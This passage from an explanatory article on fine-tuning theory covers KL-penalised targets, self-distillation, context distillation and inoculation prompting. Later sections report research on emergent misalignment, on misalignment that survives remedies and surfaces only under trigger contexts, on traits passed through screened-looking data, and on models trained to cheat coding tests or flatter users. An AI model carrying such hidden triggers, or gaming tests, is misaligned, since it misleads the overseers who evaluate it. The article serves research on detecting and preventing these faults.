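where P is the starting model and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward:

reward(text) = β × ln(target(text)/P(text)) + β × ln Z

Substituting this into the objective cancels P and leaves

objective = β × ln Z − β × KL(new model from target)

Z doesn't depend on the new model, and a KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when the new model equals the target.

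In the toy model, suppose the reward is 1 for strings that end in *x* and 0 for the others. With β = 1, the target multiplies the probabilities of *ax* and *bx* by e (about 2.72) before rescaling. After rescaling, their total probability rises from 66% to 84%.

| Distribution | ax | ay | bx | by | Ends in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.360 | 0.040 | 66% |
| β = 1 | 0.382 | 0.141 | 0.459 | 0.019 | 84% |
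| β = 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.058 | 0.510 | 0.008 | 93% |
| β = 0.2 | 0.453 | 0.003 | 0.544 | 0.000 | 99.7% |
| Exact conditional | 0.455 | 0 | 0.545 | 0 | 100% |

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. As β shrinks, the target approaches the exact conditional distribution. Soft best-of-n with λ = β approaches the same target as the number of samples grows.

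The ratio of *ax* to *bx* is 5 to 6 in every row. The penalty preserves this ratio, because without it a model that always writes *ax* earns as much reward as one that writes both. Korbak and colleagues use the term "distribution collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model writes only its highest-reward texts. They point out that even a perfect reward function wouldn't prevent it.

They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training, and that developers should first decide which distribution they want and then choose a way to approximate it. This separates choosing the wrong target, as when a reward model overrates *by*, from failing to reach the right one, as when tokens are blocked. But the result describes only the best possible model, and training may stop far from it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*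 (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) adds that developers don't always include an explicit penalty, although trained models typically stay fairly close to their starting point anyway.

### When a model can't match its target

Supervised training and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty both reduce a KL divergence between the model and a target, but in opposite directions. Supervised training averages ln(target/model) over texts from the target, so the divergence is large if the model rarely writes something the target contains. Reinforcement learning averages ln(model/target) over the model's own texts, so the divergence is large if the model writes things to which the target gives almost no probability. Both divergences are zero if the model matches the target exactly. But some conditional distributions can't be matched by any efficient next-token model, and for those the direction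 matters.

For example, suppose a model's second token can't depend on its first, and the target is *ax* half the time and *by* half the time. Supervised training makes each letter equally likely at each position. All four strings then have a probability of 0.25, so half the outputs are invalid. The other divergence is infinite if the model has any chance of writing *ay* or *bx*, so the best model always writes *ax* or always writes *by*. Every output is valid, but half of the target is missing. Both divergences are ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even though the two models fail in different ways.

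### Limits set by the starting model

A developer can't train a model on its own good outputs if it never produces any. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove a lower bound on the number of samples that training needs. Their algorithms can draw responses from the starting model or from tuned versions of it, and can request a reward for any response. In the worst case, getting close to the best model under the penalised objective takes at least roughly

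min(C, exp(R/β))

samples. R is the maximum reward, and C is the largest ratio between the target's probability for a response and the starting model's, which is the uniform coverage coefficient.

Suppose a correct answer has a probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while all other answers earn 0. With β = 0.05, the target gives the correct answer a probability of 99.8%, so the bound C is about 998,000 and training may need about a million samples. With β = 0.1, that probability is only 2.2%, and C falls to about 21,600. The stronger penalty at β = 0.1 makes the target easier to reach because the target gives the correct answer a lower probability.

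The bound applies to samples, not to reward evaluations, which can take much more time or money if they require a human expert or a slow proof checker. An algorithm that seeks out informative responses can use far fewer evaluations than C, but it still needs samples to find those responses. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that needs few evaluations and a number of samples that grows only polynomially with C. They also prove that changes to the training objective alone can't achieve both.

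Working one step at a time may reduce the number of samples needed. If a correct answer needs 20 particular tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, the ratio for the whole answer can reach 10²⁰, but the ratio for each token is at most 10. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the smaller ratio is the relevant one when exploring token by token. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning can reach very unlikely solutions if it produces enough successes along the way. The theorems cover a simplified model, similar to a network in which only the last layer is trainable, so we can't use them to predict how many samples a particular training run will need.

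### Variety among correct answers

If all correct answers earn the same reward, the target formula leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. But in practice, reinforcement learning often narrows the range of correct answers a model produces, as the falling pass@k scores in some earlier studies suggest. Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied a related method that can reduce variety even at its theoretical optimum.

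In this method, a form of self-distillation, a model writes several answers to a question. A program picks a correct one and shows it to a copy of the model, called the teacher. The original model sees only the question, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The model therefore gets feedback on every token, not just one score per answer. But the teacher prefers answers that resemble the one it has seen, which is more likely to be a common answer than a rare one. With a penalty of strength β, the target is

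target(text) ∝ P(text) × exp(s(text)/(1 + β))

s(text) is the average of ln(P(text | shown answer)/P(text)) over the answers the program might show. It measures how much showing a correct answer raises the probability of the text.

Suppose only *ax* and *bx* are correct in the toy model, and showing the teacher one of them multiplies its odds relative to the other by four. *bx* starts with 55% of the correct strings. With no penalty, its share rises to 58% after one full round of training, then to 63%, 71% and 81% over the next three rounds. Plain filtering would leave it at 55%.

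Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions in four areas of science.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

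Self-distillation did at least as well with one attempt but worse with 16. Some of the difference at 16 attempts may come from guessing, a problem that a second experiment avoids. In that experiment, Qwen3-1.7B had to find paths through graphs with several routes to the goal, some shorter and easier than others. When a missing edge closed off some of the routes, the self-distilled model failed almost completely. Showing the teacher a more varied set of correct paths didn't help.

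Next-token entropy was a poor measure of this loss. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher entropy than the models trained by reinforcement learning, but solved fewer new problems when given extra attempts. A model can have high entropy because it varies its wording a lot, even if it repeats the same approach.

#### Sampling different approaches

Plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning has a milder version of the same problem. Independent samples mostly repeat the model's most likely approach, so the training data does too. Gurung and colleagues instead ask the model for several approaches to a problem, either as a list with probabilities (verbalized sampling) or as branches of a decision tree (a method they call GROOT). They then instruct the model to write one solution using each approach, and train it on the solutions without those instructions.

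They tested this on programming problems that Qwen3-4B had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The table shows average results on two benchmarks that were not in the training data. "Ordinary" means independent samples.

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 ordinary samples per problem, correct ones kept | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 64 ordinary samples at temperature 1.5, correct ones kept | 0.3% | 7.9% |
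| 4 samples with GROOT, correct ones kept | 1.4% | 15.5% |
| 4 samples with verbalized sampling, correct ones kept | 1.8% | 17.5% |
| 4 samples with verbalized sampling, incorrect ones kept | 1.1% | 14.8% |

Wrong solutions from varied approaches were more useful than correct solutions from ordinary sampling. This agrees with an earlier result by Fithian and colleagues, who improved pass@100 without checking any solutions. The training seems to make the model try approaches it already knows but rarely chooses. Keeping only correct solutions still added 2.7 points with verbalized sampling.

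The small model's own varied samples were also better training data than solutions from a much larger model. In a comparison with a longer response limit, they gave a pass@64 of 22.8%, compared with 13.4% for ordinary samples from a 235-billion-parameter model. The advantage remained after reinforcement learning, with GROOT highest at 18.0% and ordinary samples at 10.9%. For a second model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, all versions reached a similar level after reinforcement learning, and the only benefit of varied data was reaching it faster.

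These varied training sets are designed to differ from the model's exact conditional distribution over correct solutions. This helps a developer who wants the model to solve new problems over repeated attempts, but it would make a simulation less accurate if the simulation needs each kind of answer at its natural frequency.

### Sampling with a prompt and training without it

Gurung and colleagues' hidden instructions are an example of a more general technique called context distillation. A developer samples responses with a helpful prompt in place, removes the prompt and trains the model on what remains. If training succeeds, the new model's distribution without the prompt matches the old one's distribution with it:

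P_new(response | question) = P_old(response | prompt, question)

Suppose a prompt identifies Ben as the writer, and the toy model then produces *bx* 72% of the time, *ax* 18%, *by* 8% and *ay* 2%. After training on these strings without the prompt, the model writes like Ben by default. The developer no longer has to include the prompt, and a later message can't override it by contradicting it. The same procedure can combine prompts. If half the samples come from a prompt about Ben and half from one about Ann, the trained model approaches the average of the two distributions.

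The responses must make sense without the prompt. Gurung and colleagues discarded any that explicitly mentioned the suggested approach, since training on them would teach the model to refer to instructions that aren't there. Similarly, if the prompt contains the answer to a question, the model learns to state that answer confidently but may not learn how to work out the answer to a new question.

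Self-distillation is also a form of context distillation in which the teacher sees a correct answer and the student does not. The loss of variety it causes shows that training can make a prompt's unintended effects permanent along with the intended ones.

### Adding a prompt that asks for the fault

Inoculation prompting does the reverse. When training data shows both a useful trait and an unwanted one, the developer adds a prompt that requests the unwanted trait. After training, the developer removes the prompt and hopes the unwanted trait disappears with it.

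*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) demonstrated this on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits from this data. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English when tested without the prompt, but still often used capitals. A training prompt about capitals reduced the capitals instead of the Spanish. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding the Spanish prompt to the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

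The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated this broad misalignment on three datasets. The prompt described only general malice, though, and the models still wrote insecure code when it was removed.

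#### Why asking for a trait can suppress it

The training data doesn't determine what the model will do without the prompt. A model trained on Spanish answers to requests for Spanish could learn to speak Spanish always or only when asked. Tan and colleagues suggest that training changes the model less when the prompt already makes the answer likely. When the model chooses between two tokens, one training example changes the gap between their logits in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's token. If Spanish has a probability of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.99 with it, the prompt reduces this factor from 0.99 to 0.01.

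Several experiments support this explanation. Prompts on the same subject that didn't mention the fault had little effect. Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond in Spanish when its prompt was "You are Bob". Afterwards, this prompt worked almost as well as an explicit request for Spanish. The effect was weaker in a similar test with capitals and the name Alice.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, put the idea into an equation:

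change without the prompt = k × (level after training − level the prompt produces before training)

The levels measure how strongly the model shows a trait, and k is the share of the change that carries over when the prompt is absent. Suppose training brings a trait to 90% and k is 1. If the prompt already produces the trait 80% of the time, the trait rises by 10 points without the prompt. If the prompt produces it only 20% of the time, the trait rises by 70 points. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 for most traits.

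The equation suggests that a prompt can be chosen with little compute by measuring, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the trait. Wichers and colleagues tested this on models trained to cheat on coding tests, agree with users' wrong answers, rely on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, or write toxic replies. The correlation between a prompt's strength on this measure and its success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The measurement didn't help for Qwen 2 7B, a base model that didn't follow the instructions, although some of the prompts still worked.

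The equation also explains a failure in which a prompt asking for playfulness prevented GPT-4.1 mini from learning empathy from responses that were both playful and empathetic. Playful responses already tend to be empathetic, so the prompt left little of either trait for training to add. Small changes in wording also mattered. On the task about users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

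#### The trait under other prompts

A model may have learned bad behaviour even if it rarely shows it without the prompt. Tan and colleagues brought back misalignment in their inoculated models with prompts such as "You are evil", and to some extent with "You write insecure code". Even "You write secure code" had this effect. Simple obedience can't explain that last result, because the prompt asks for the opposite of insecure code.

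They found the same thing in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. These models sometimes gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", but the original model never did. Inoculation therefore both reduces learning and ties part of what the model learns to contexts that resemble the training prompt.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found similar leftover misalignment after inoculation and after two other common remedies, diluting bad data with harmless data and training afterwards on examples of good behaviour. After any of the three, a model could pass standard evaluations but remain broadly misaligned in contexts that acted as triggers. These triggers can be hard to predict, so a developer can't simply test all of them.

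Inoculation can also make a model easier to misuse. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it increased compliance with direct requests for the unwanted behaviour. Inoculation also requires the developer to know what the unwanted trait is before training starts.

#### Adding clean examples

Plain inoculation gives the model no examples of how to behave when the prompt doesn't call for the fault. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add such examples through a method called stratified inoculation prompting. It needs a small set of clean examples, which show the useful trait without the fault. These are 5% of the data, but the method repeats them until they make up 25% of training. It pairs them with varied prompts that don't call for the fault, including neutral instructions, unrelated facts and explicit instructions not to show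 it. All the other examples get the inoculation prompt.

The table shows how strongly models displayed each fault, from 0 to 100, averaged over six kinds of prompt that didn't ask for it. The last column is for models trained on a full-sized set of clean examples, which developers usually don't have.

| Fault | Plain inoculation | Stratified | All clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering agreement | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
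| Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous extreme-sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Plain inoculation did badly at reducing harmful advice, even with a prompt that named the exact fault. It was more effective at reducing broad misalignment. For the model trained on financial advice, 76.0% of answers to unrelated questions were harmful without inoculation, compared with 28.5% with the plain method and 12.6% with the stratified one.

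A simpler alternative is to train only on the small clean set. For financial advice, this gave a lower fault score of 9.5, but the model scored only 34.2 on the useful trait, the use of technical terms, compared with 80.1 for stratified inoculation. The choice therefore depends on how much the developer needs the flawed examples.

Repeating the clean examples helped even when they kept the inoculation prompt, but pairing them with varied prompts helped more. Sorting flawed examples as clean raised the fault scores substantially, because it teaches the model to show the fault without being asked. Sorting clean examples as flawed, and so giving them the inoculation prompt, had little effect on those scores, so a developer should treat doubtful examples as flawed.

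Prompting can still trigger the fault. With the original inoculation prompt, the model trained on capitals scored 90.6. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this effect by also including clean responses under the inoculation prompt. In another version, they trained the model to show the fault mainly when the prompt came with a password, which a company could remove from users' messages. Neither version removed the fault completely, and they didn't search systematically for other prompts that might trigger it.

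### Traits in harmless-looking data

Sorting examples works only if someone can recognise the bad ones. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that a model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. Tan and colleagues repeated one of the paper's experiments. They told GPT-4.1 that it loved owls, had it write about 30,000 lists of random numbers, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the lists without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model answered "owl" about 10% of the time and the fine-tuned model 25%.

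This is context distillation, but nobody can see the instruction's effect in the text. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the model writes, and training on those numbers moves the weights towards ones that would produce them. Suppose each list is on average 1% more likely with the owl instruction than without it. One list is then almost no evidence of the instruction, so a reader who checks the lists one at a time would find nothing to remove. But 30,000 lists together favour the instruction by odds of about e³⁰⁰ to 1. Training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but it can respond to the same small differences.

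Inoculation prompts that mentioned owls stopped the trait from spreading. Even a prompt about hating owls worked, but one about loving birds didn't. The model may therefore have learned a preference for the word "owl" rather than a general fondness for the animal. Tan and colleagues call these results preliminary. Inoculation again requires knowing which trait to name.

Other hidden effects can be more serious than a preference for an animal. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.
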